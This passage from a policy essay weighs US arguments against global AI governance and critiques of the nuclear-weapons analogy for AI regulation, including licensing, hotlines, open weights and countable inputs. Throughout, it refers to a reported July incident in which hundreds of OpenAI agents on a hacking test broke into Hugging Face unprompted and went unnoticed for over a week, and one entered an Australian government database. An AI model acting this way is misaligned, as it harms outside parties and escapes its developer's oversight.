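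Incident reports are a more promising place to start. The 20 countries and the EU could each require any company that sells AI in their markets to tell them within days if one of its agents enters a computer system on their territory. They could then share the reports with one another, as their leaders have proposed. Such a law would have given Albanese's government a legal right to hear promptly that OpenAI's agent had entered the Australian database, though it would not have prevented the entry. The United States would still have to agree to any limits on what OpenAI may train or under what safeguards.

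## The United States government's case against global governance

American companies lead the field, so a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without the United States. President Trump's administration rejects the idea of one, and did so well before the July attack on Hugging Face. In February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told an AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to the official text, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Kratsios had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, and the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On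 AI* praised that speech.

US officials opposed global governance of AI before the incidents of 2026, so their position cannot depend on whether those incidents were serious. The objections about growth, sovereignty and rival powers would still need an answer even if someone refuted Trump's claim that AI risk is a hoax, which gets most of the attention.

### Is the danger a hoax?

In a series of posts on 14 September, the day before Bengio spoke to AFP, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea that robots "will be marching into our Cities" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He compared the fear of AI to warnings about climate change. He repeated the comparison at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, where he said the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*,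 2026).

Climate change is a poor example for him, because the world has warmed roughly as much as scientists predicted. A more reasonable version of his argument is that experts disagree about forecasts of human extinction, which rest on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the recent fears overblown, and Yann LeCun has similar doubts. The July incident doesn't show that AI could take over the world, because the agents were trying to pass a test and OpenAI could shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

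It does show that hundreds of agents can attack a company without being told to, and that their developer can fail to notice for more than a week. Someone could agree with Trump about the robots and still want a rule that addresses both problems. Bengio's case for international controls doesn't depend on the robots either.

Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would want regulation, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because they can afford the lawyers and their smaller competitors can't, and a licence for frontier AI could easily give them the same advantage. Some critics call the warnings themselves marketing. Bengio replied that independent experts had validated the reports.

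The order of events supports him. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted its part. In September the Australian prime minister announced that one of OpenAI's agents had accessed a government database. Both announcements came from the victims, which would be unusual for a marketing campaign. But a company can tell the truth about an accident and still ask for rules that suit it, so Trump's suspicion remains useful when companies propose the details of regulation.

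Trump's own remedy is much less convincing. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he considers himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. According to Roytburg, Trump wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, and added that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. It is odd to stress this power while calling AI risks a hoax. A president also can't respond to a problem nobody has told him about, and in July even OpenAI didn't know about one for more than a week.

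Kratsios gave the Security Council a better argument on 23 September. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He could be right even if the danger is real, but only if the drawbacks of controls outweigh their benefits or an international body is the wrong way to impose them.

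### Growth and medicine

Trump told the General Assembly that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, but added that the United States would watch the technology closely, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for economic affairs, had made the same case at more length on 25 June at a summit in Washington, where he presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity that more than 20 countries support. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, added that companies, not governments, had built the frontier of technology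 in the United States. In April, Helberg had attacked the European Union's technology rules for discouraging joint work with Americans, according to Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026).

This argument is strongest in medicine. Suppose AI could produce a treatment for a common cancer two years sooner. If controls on AI prevented that, the deaths from that cancer during those two years would count against the controls, even though nobody could trace them to a particular rule. Critics have made this argument for decades about drug licensing, one of Bengio's models for AI controls. After the United States tightened its drug law in 1962, many new medicines reached American patients later than European ones. But Congress passed that law because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Frances Kelsey, an American regulator, had refused to approve it.

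How much a rule would slow growth depends on the rule. Requiring incident reports would delay almost nothing. Compulsory insurance would raise costs, mostly for companies that insurers consider dangerous. Doctors and chemists could go on using existing models under any of the proposals in this debate, and even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty makes exceptions for medicine. A strict rule requiring developers to prove a model safe before training it would slow growth far more, because nobody knows how to do that yet. Trump's argument is therefore strong against a pause, and anyone who wants one should say how much growth it would prevent.

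The industrial revolution had safety rules too. In 1852, after exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats, Congress required federal inspectors to test the boilers and license the engineers. Americans kept building steam engines after the law passed. The law is a good precedent for regulating AI, but not for doing so through the UN, since Congress acted alone.

Officials also argue that slowing down would let China win. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by the broadcaster NPR, describes Trump as treating any curb on AI as a threat to American dominance. House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited China and said that companies, rather than Congress, were responsible for policing safety. Landau was more confident about the race, saying that when the United States and like-minded countries unleash their private sectors, "no state-directed rival can keep pace".

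If Landau is right, the United States has some time for safety tests. He could answer that it leads only because it doesn't slow its companies down, but then the size of the lead matters, and a few weeks of testing would use up much less of it than a pause of several years. Johnson's position has a simpler problem, because several of the companies have asked not to have the responsibility. The British Foreign Secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that their leaders were saying "in stark terms that it cannot be left to them".

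### Sovereignty and rival powers

Trump told the General Assembly, "There is no global government," according to IANS's *Trump criticises UN, multilateralism, declares 'there's no global govt'* (2026). Roytburg reports that he also dismissed proposals for international oversight of AI as a "globalist scheme". The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "We will never put international order above US interests", according to Watkins's *International system 'broken' and US will continue to act alone, Rubio says* (2026). That same afternoon, Kratsios warned the Security Council about drifting into global governance.

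None of these statements explains in much detail what an international body would do wrong, but the full argument isn't hard to work out, and it is better than the slogans.

International rules constrain some countries more than others. An American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, press leaks and testimony from its own staff, while a closed state can hide a violation for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States, which had already given up its own weapons, complied. The leading country in AI also has the most to lose from limits that apply to every country.

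Rivals could also use the institution. Landau criticised the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed in 2025, and called AI global governance a "myth" that his audience should help dispel. If every state had one vote, China might well find a majority for rules that hurt American companies and leave its own open-source developers alone.

These arguments support designing a treaty carefully much more strongly than they support refusing to discuss one. The United States can veto any Security Council resolution, and no treaty binds it unless two thirds of the Senate agree. In nuclear affairs, it used international institutions greatly to its advantage. In 1953, President Eisenhower proposed what became the IAEA, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States keep its nuclear weapons while requiring countries without them to accept inspections.

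The term "global governance" is also too broad. A world authority that could forbid an American training run would greatly limit American sovereignty. An agreement to report accidents would limit it about as much as the convention on nuclear accidents does, and a national licence wouldn't limit it at all.

Bengio answered the argument from sovereignty by saying that the Council faced a threat "that none can contain alone", BNN Bloomberg reports. That overstates the present situation, since Congress could license most of the leading companies by itself. The claim seems more accurate for Australia, which could not even make OpenAI report its agent's entry promptly. Americans will be in the same position once a foreign developer has equally capable agents.

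### Rules among allies

The administration's alternative to the UN is Pax Silica, a coalition of friendly countries that cooperate on chips, minerals and AI. In February, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offered "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative to global governance. At the coalition's second summit in June, Helberg renamed this "innovation sovereignty". In his sense, a country can be sovereign without making its own chips and models, as long as it can "contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs" in partnership with others. In an essay two days earlier, he had argued that countries trying to build everything at home would spend enormous sums on copies of what already exists, according to Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies*.

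Helberg's economic argument is fairly sensible. Few countries could build a competitive frontier model, and most would be better off spending the money on something else. But it doesn't answer Bengio, because Helberg was mainly arguing with governments that want home-grown AI, and a country could take his advice on chips and still want inspectors.

Allied governments could also set safety rules together. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that a State Department official saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, and that talks with allies were continuing. A small group of allies would agree sooner than the whole UN. The group includes countries essential to the chip supply chain, which would give it real power over who can train a large model. But so far it has used that position to promote AI,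 and an agreement without China would leave out the only country besides the United States with companies near the frontier.

Some allies want more than this. Australia and Singapore joined Pax Silica early, and their leaders also signed the 21 September call for mandatory testing and a possible international institution.

### Control by order

The administration controls AI much more than its speeches suggest. On 12 June it moved to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced model, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Rubio later sent American diplomats talking points on the anger abroad. Helberg spoke against technological self-sufficiency 13 days after the move. His listeners had just learned that Washington could cut them off from the best American model, which is the main reason a government might want its own. In September, Kratsios assured the Council that the United States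 wanted its allies "to share in the benefits of this technology".

The Pentagon has also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a step it rarely takes, and Roytburg reports that the administration delayed the release of the company's Mythos model. The Pentagon objected to limits Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, so the dispute had little to do with safety. But a government that can delay a model's release is already doing part of a licensing authority's job. The White House had also drafted its order for a joint regulator before that plan stalled.

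Policy towards China is similarly mixed. Officials say that curbs at home would help China catch up, yet the administration approved the sale of some Nvidia AI chips to Chinese buyers. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Helberg defended the exports by arguing that the race requires spreading American technology as well as inventing it. This has some merit, since Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei. But selling chips to a rival would probably help it more than requiring a safety test in California would. And although Trump calls the danger a hoax, his government agreed with China in September on how to handle AI incidents.

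Trump and his officials seem to object mainly to rules that would bind them, rather than to government power over AI. Bengio's licences would also give governments power, but a company would know in advance what evidence it had to produce, and the same standard would apply to its competitors. An order from the White House can come without warning and single out a company whose chief executive has annoyed the president. (Trump named Dario Amodei in the post about his criminal and regulatory powers.)

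### Support and dissent in the United States

Ashley Gold, who covers technology for Semafor, argued on 25 September that the White House and its allies were "lonely" in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026), Gold contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. Xi had urged safeguards to keep AI under human control on a visit to the White House the day before, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

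Gold is right about what leaders say, but the administration is less isolated when judged by what governments have agreed to do. Russia also wants each state to set its own controls, and most of the other large powers had not signed the September call when it appeared. If Trump dropped his objections, some of these governments might have to decide whether to act on what their leaders have said.

The government's most awkward domestic opponents are the leaders of the AI companies it says it is protecting. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, had joined the call to prohibit superintelligence the year before.

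In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with competition against China, four in five Americans said the government should put safety and data security first even if that slowed AI down. This is weak evidence of support for a treaty, because the question was about their own government and people often favor safety when a pollster doesn't say what they would have to give up for it. But it suggests that Trump could accept domestic rules without much political risk.

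Congress could pass such rules by itself, but most members had left Washington by mid-September to campaign for the November elections. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, described executives who were warmly received at the White House but were preparing for a Democratic Congress. A new majority could hold hearings and write a licensing bill, but Trump could veto the bill, and Congress cannot make a president negotiate a treaty.

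Some American specialists see a little room for diplomacy. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump Said at the UN Was Important* (2026), Esther Brimmer, a former assistant secretary of state, took the General Assembly speech as a sign that the United States was not ready to leave the UN altogether. An administration that stays in the UN can still take part in a narrow agreement, even if it vetoes a broad one.

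### "Superintelligence" as official policy

In September, Trump began to call AI "superintelligence". He uses the word for the technology in general, including products already on sale, whereas campaigners such as Andrea Miotti mean a future system far more capable than people. So Trump's promise to encourage superintelligence doesn't necessarily cover the systems they want to ban.

His officials have adopted the word. By November the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also used the word for a dialogue with China that he announced that month. Holding a dialogue about shared dangers differs from calling them a hoax, but Bessent offered no limits.

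The renamed centre is formally an independent part of the department. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of the president's offices, which raised concerns about their independence. Those concerns also matter abroad, because other governments would need to believe that the testers could publish a result the president didn't like if they were to rely on American tests instead of an international inspector.

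## Analysts who say the nuclear comparison misleads

Most of the critics who think nuclear weapons are a poor guide to AI policy want governments to do more about AI, and several specialise in nuclear policy. The Trump administration, by contrast, would reject international controls on AI whatever AI was compared with. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison seems to have prevailed over comparisons with electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things.

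### A technology with many uses

About a year before the attack on Hugging Face, Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University made the broadest case against the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point out that nuclear technology matters to world politics mainly because of the bomb, and that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and in their view it is "not a weapon at all".

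They therefore want separate rules for each sector, mostly from existing institutions. Bank regulators would deal with AI in lending, for example, and the people who test weapons would deal with AI in weapons. Their models include the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. They think that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work.

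If Horowitz and Kahn are right, caps on arsenals, bans on new countries acquiring weapons and IAEA inspections are bad models for AI. Hotlines would still be useful, since governments need to explain accidents to each other whatever the cause. Licensing would too, because the Food and Drug Administration is itself a licensing authority, and no company may sell a new drug in the United States without its approval. Horowitz and Kahn therefore reject the nuclear comparison much more firmly than they reject requiring permission.

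The July attack exposes a gap in their plan. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test inside the company that built them, and no regulator of banks, medicines or aviation would have had authority over the test. Sector rules work well for regulating how a model is used, but badly for regulating what happens before it is put to use.

Horowitz and Kahn also respond to the fear that AI will help people make weapons of mass destruction, arguing that training more physics PhDs would help people make them too, yet nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while a developer can start a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon.

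They also argue that a country either has the bomb or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how every other country treats its owner. AI, they say, is more like engines or electricity, where performance matters, not mere possession. This is a good reason not to copy the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which depends on a clear line between states with the bomb and states without it, but it is a much weaker argument against caps. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, which would be hard to explain if possession were all that mattered, and the later arms treaties dealt with quantities.

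Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create such a line by giving whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Much of the debate is about superintelligence. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare its arrival, in particular, with the birth of nuclear weapons. Someone could accept everything Horowitz and Kahn write about today's AI and still want a treaty on superintelligence.

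Their remaining argument is that AI has no ingredient as scarce and controllable as uranium or plutonium. This counts most directly against inspections and bans on new owners.

### Who decides to release a model

In the United States, the president alone can order the launch of nuclear weapons. Rebecca Gibbons compares this with the power of people such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading AI companies and can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She notes that a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when other people use it to design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

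Gibbons thinks the comparison is useful here because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and most Americans tell pollsters that this authority makes them uncomfortable. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. None of the five nuclear tools deals with who gives the order, so her argument doesn't count against any of them. Her argument supports licensing, which would give somebody outside the company a say.

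Her argument has one important limit, which is that some harm comes before release, as it did in July.

She also quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the nuclear world "holds no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve. Governments that have nuclear weapons try to keep others from getting them, while AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models.

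The nearest nuclear parallel is Atoms for Peace, the programme under which the United States helped other countries obtain research reactors and training from the 1950s onwards. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, though both suppliers had understood that their help was for peaceful purposes. But the technology went to dozens of governments, whereas a popular AI model has millions of anonymous users.

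This objection undermines bans on new owners, since a company cannot stop a capability from spreading while selling it to the public. It also makes caps seem irrelevant. Licensing withstands the objection well, because medicine regulators already decide whether the public may have a product.

### Safety and the new Manhattan Project

Gibbons also discusses safety and the habit of calling AI development a new Manhattan Project, after the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

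Safety means something different for a nuclear weapon and an AI model. A nuclear weapon ideally sits unused, and its designers must make sure that it never explodes by accident or is set off by a thief. Since the 1960s, American designers have used coded locks called permissive action links for this. An AI model has to be safe while it is working, for many people at once and on tasks its developer never thought of. A lock can keep thieves away from a model, but it can't stop the model from misbehaving when an authorized person uses it. A nuclear reactor is a closer match because it also has to be safe while running. The difference is therefore an argument against borrowing safety methods from nuclear weapons, but not against using reactor licensing as a model for AI.

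The Manhattan Project has become a common model for AI policy in Washington. Gibbons recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China wanted the government to pursue advanced AI through a similar crash programme. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time and space to address the threats from advanced AI.

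She has a strong case. The Manhattan Project was a race to build a weapon, and anyone who takes it as the model for AI will treat caps, inspections and licences as delays. The project also outlasted the threat of a German bomb, which had led many of its scientists to join. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers had learned from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near having one, but work at Los Alamos continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. China is a much more serious competitor in AI than Germany turned out to be with the bomb, but the episode still shows how hard it is to stop a crash programme.

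AI development is also organised differently from nuclear weapons work. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that private companies own most of the ideas and make most of the investment in AI, so governments can no longer hope to monopolise it. In 1942 the US government could start and stop bomb work because it was the only customer. Poneman cites an estimate that the business opportunity in AI is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world economy's yearly output, and concedes that it might be wildly overstated. A much smaller sum would still keep companies racing. Controls on AI therefore have to change what companies find profitable. Licensing and compulsory insurance do this, but treaties between governments do it only through national law.

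### Rules at home before treaties

Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discuss the comparison in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), an episode of Panda's podcast. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks and should come first, and they say the same of nuclear weapons.

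On this view, caps, bans on new owners and inspections are premature, and licensing should come first. Hotlines presumably needn't wait, since governments can agree to answer them before passing any laws.

The design of nuclear safeguards supports these analysts. Each state with a full safeguards agreement must run its own system for recording its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check those records. A government that doesn't know what its AI companies are doing has no comparable records to show an inspector.

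Domestic law can make international agreement harder. In the summer of 1946, while diplomats were still discussing the Baruch Plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. The act put the American programme under civilian control and ended most sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952. An American AI law could easily have a similar effect if it treated safety research as a national secret or kept allies out of testing.

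Smaller countries would also have to wait for others to act, because most of the AI agents that reach their computers, like the one in Australia's health database, come from abroad. "Home first" is therefore good advice for the United States and China but much less useful for Australia.

### A balance of power that keeps moving

Garrison Moratto argues in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (2026) that a static balance of power, negotiated in the manner of old nuclear doctrines, will not bring strategic stability in the age of powerful AI. He claims that stability will come only from control "of the continuum", by which he presumably means AI's continuing improvement.

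His objection applies mostly to caps. A cap fixes a ratio between two sides, and it's useful only if that ratio still matters in a few years. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads made sense for as long as the treaty lasted, because a warhead in 2026 was about as destructive as one in 2010. A limit on AI models might be out of date almost as soon as it was negotiated. The objection doesn't apply to hotlines and licensing, which don't depend on a balance between sides, and inspections would still be useful for checking other kinds of rules.

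However, the nuclear balance changed more than the objection assumes. SALT I counted missile launchers and not warheads, and both superpowers went on to fit several warheads to each missile. Within a few years the limit restricted their arsenals much less, but the governments learned from the mistake and counted warheads in START I. An AI agreement could presumably cope with some change too if it were revised regularly, though far more often than a missile treaty.

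It is also hard to see what would replace the balance. If "control of the continuum" means staying ahead at every step, it is a plan for winning the race that every rival can also adopt.

### Slow damage and resilience

Other analysts think the comparison encourages people to prepare for the wrong kind of disaster. *Today's AI Threat*, a short article from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, likens the danger from AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would darken the sky and ruin harvests far from the war. According to the article, damage from AI spreads through disinformation, polarisation and loss of trust, and its course is uncertain. The article warns that treating AI like a sudden nuclear strike could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous.

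The July attack doesn't fit this view well, since it was sudden and had an identifiable culprit. But it began with small things that nobody understood, such as a message board, so perhaps both views are partly right. Hotlines suit sudden events, but neither they nor caps would do much about a slow loss of trust. Licensing could help if the authority assessed a model's effects on society as well as its ability to hack.

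*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so their position differs sharply from Trump's. But they argue that people and organisations adapt slowly, and that this will determine the pace of AI's effects more than its capabilities will. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence must follow. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

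Resilience means that a hospital can keep treating patients after a cyberattack, or that a bank can restore its records. It isn't an argument against any of the five nuclear tools, but it competes with caps, bans and inspections for money and political attention. It fits well with licensing and with hotlines, which can warn a hospital in time. Its great advantage is that a country can build it without a rival's consent. It also works against accidents, criminals and foreign armies.

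The nuclear precedent for resilience is discouraging, though. During the Cold War, governments built fallout shelters and taught schoolchildren to hide under their desks, but neither would have made a full nuclear war tolerable. Better defences are an excellent answer if AI can do only what it did in July, but they would be of little use against a system that people could not stop.

### What defenders of the comparison claim

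The most systematic defence comes from Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI. She sorted them into four problem areas:

1. the early development of a powerful technology and the first attempts to govern it;
2. international security and strategy;
3. international institutions and agreements;
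4. domestic safety regulation.

Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list. The scholars she reviews generally agree, for instance, that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses. Her main finding is that most of the comparison's value doesn't depend on the two technologies being alike.

The comparison gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry. One work, by Stafford and colleagues, combines the theory of nuclear arms races with the theory of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner, and the danger is especially high when competitors are nearly level. Neither result depends on AI resembling a nuclear bomb, and both would be useful to anyone designing safety rules.

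The nuclear comparison also provides warnings. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project found that Soviet spies got through some of the tightest security in the world. He concludes that an AI company can't plan to put off its safety research until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals will have the key ideas and be close behind. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Hatz counts even the discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a lesson, so she can treat the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" as evidence for her side.

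This makes her position slightly too easy to defend. If the comparison is useful both when it fits and when it doesn't, no difference between AI and nuclear weapons could count against it. Her selection of works also favours her conclusion. Of the works that discussed the comparison, she included only those that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations, and people who think the comparison is a mistake have little reason to do either. Her review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but much weaker evidence that it leads governments to better decisions.

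The last function of the nuclear comparison that Hatz identifies is to make bold ideas respectable. Because serious people proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, people can now propose international control of computing power without sounding like cranks. This is true, but the comparison can also make bad ideas respectable, such as the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI, which invoked a precedent from the same decade.

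Hatz is most persuasive about domestic regulation, where the research is newest and, as she says, quite optimistic. That research covers how reactor operators prove that a risk is below a set limit, how they report accidents and near misses, and how the law divides liability between them, their insurers and the government. These problems are common to dangerous industries, and most of the critics' objections don't apply to them.

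The comparison also has defenders on the American right. Rob Maness, a retired Air Force colonel, made the case for it on the conservative site Townhall four days after Trump told the UN that he would not rein in AI. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, Maness (2026) wants to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI so that human beings remain accountable for it. He focuses on deterrence, arms control and non-proliferation, the parts of nuclear history that Horowitz and Kahn consider least useful.

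Nuclear forces are a sensible model for accountability because every launch needs an order from a named person, whereas no human ordered the July attack on Hugging Face. But Gibbons's point about sole authority is a useful correction, since a system with clear accountability can still leave the decision to one person, who may judge badly.

### An AI model that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to copy. One of them could realistically do this with a model that can break into companies as well as the agents did in July, since OpenAI expects open-source developers to reach comparable capabilities soon. How much the five tools would help depends greatly on whether the weights have already been published.

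| Tool | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on arsenals | A limit on training could prevent the model | Nobody can count the copies |
| Ban on new owners | The developer can keep the weights and guard them | Anyone with suitable computers can become an owner |
| Inspections | Inspectors can check tests and security at the developer | Inspectors can't find every copy |
| Hotlines | A government can warn others of the danger | Governments can tell each other who is attacking and how to defend |
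| Licensing | An authority can refuse permission | An authority can bind lawful businesses but not criminals |

The nuclear case is only partly comparable. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design within about three years. Non-proliferation survived because a design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. An AI model's published weights are more like a finished bomb than a design, because the hard and expensive work is already done. A user still needs computers to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

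Defenders of nuclear lessons concede much of this. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on chips but, according to Hatz, think that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that little can stop an openly released model from spreading, and they preferred norms of behaviour to attempts to lock AI down. Norms would influence governments and most companies but wouldn't deter extortion gangs.

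The case also poses problems for several of the critics. Horowitz and Kahn use open models as evidence against non-proliferation, and they are right that anyone can copy and modify them. But their own remedy doesn't fully address the problem either, because regulators can tell hospitals and banks how to use a downloaded model, but a person who uses it to attack them isn't in a regulated sector. LaRoche and Panda's advice works only if every country with a capable developer follows it, including China.

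Moratto's objection is stronger, since a balance of power between states matters little when the attacker could be a student. But his remedy would not work, because no state can control how people improve a model when thousands of them are modifying it at home.

The argument from *Foreign Affairs* fits the case exactly. Resilience is the critics' only remedy that still works properly after a model's weights are published, but it takes time to build. Horowitz and Kahn point out that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and that what matters is how the country uses it. The same applies to withholding a model's weights. If a licensing authority delayed publication by a year, and banks and hospitals used that year to fix their software, the delay would help a great deal even though the weights were eventually published.

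A licence for publishing weights would have to be stricter than a licence for a reactor, because a regulator that later finds a fault can order a reactor shut down but can't recall published weights.

### How far the objections apply to Bengio

In the AFP interview, Bengio compared AI with nuclear weapons only as an international challenge. He did not say that AI is a weapon, and several of these objections apply only to people who do. Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI is not a weapon doesn't contradict his remark, and neither does their contrast between having the bomb and not having it. Moratto's argument about a static balance would count against Ferguson's proposal for a détente between Washington and Beijing, but Bengio asked the Security Council for neither caps nor a balance. The difference between warhead safety and AI safety doesn't affect his argument either, since his nuclear example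 was energy.

Bengio's position is quite close to that of some critics of the nuclear comparison. Horowitz and Kahn had already chosen the regulators of medicine and aviation as examples to follow, and Bengio cited both industries to the Security Council. They would still disagree about what to license, because he wants the model itself to require permission and they want rules for its uses. The July attack supports Bengio's view on this point, because it came from a model that had no public use.

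The public release of models is a bigger problem for Bengio. He asked that no company or state build AI capable of large-scale harm, and a single developer who publishes such a model defeats that demand everywhere at once. That risk is also a good argument for his other rule, that developers should prove a system safe before deploying it, and for applying the rule in every country with a capable developer.

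LaRoche and Panda's objection applies more to where Bengio made his case than to what he asked for. He presented licences and compulsory insurance to the Security Council, but these are matters for national legislatures. He could reasonably answer that the Council had invited him, and that he has spent years asking legislatures for the same things, with little success in the United States.

The call for resilience points to the largest omission in Bengio's speech, since none of his seven demands to the Council would help a hospital or a bank withstand an attack by AI agents.

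## Whether AI has anything that can be counted like uranium

Horowitz and Kahn object that AI has no ingredient as scarce and controllable as uranium or plutonium. A treaty that sets a numerical limit needs something countable to limit, though a licensing authority can ask a company for evidence of safety without counting anything.

### Why nuclear material works

Every nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The share is typically 3% to 5% in fuel for power reactors and about 90% in bombs. Raising it usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then separate it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Few countries have plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

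The IAEA counts nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (which the agency defines as at least 20% uranium-235). Inspectors can weigh the material, analyse samples and compare the results with the owner's records.

The nuclear figures are less certain than they seem. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kg of plutonium, and that the IAEA should cut its significant quantities to an eighth. Weighing is also inexact. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

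But after half a century of better bomb design, experts disagree by only a factor of eight about how much plutonium a bomb needs. No design lets a state build a bomb from a gram of plutonium, and plutonium from 1960 is still usable today.

Nuclear material also gives some evidence of what its owner intends. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that bomb-grade enrichment has no peaceful purpose, while the same AI system might help one user design a drug and another make a nerve agent. They slightly overstate the nuclear case, since some research reactors and submarines run on highly enriched uranium. But an inspector who finds 90% enriched uranium in a country with only power reactors has reason for suspicion, and no property of a chip gives comparable evidence of its owner's intent.

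### Chips, data centres, compute and weights

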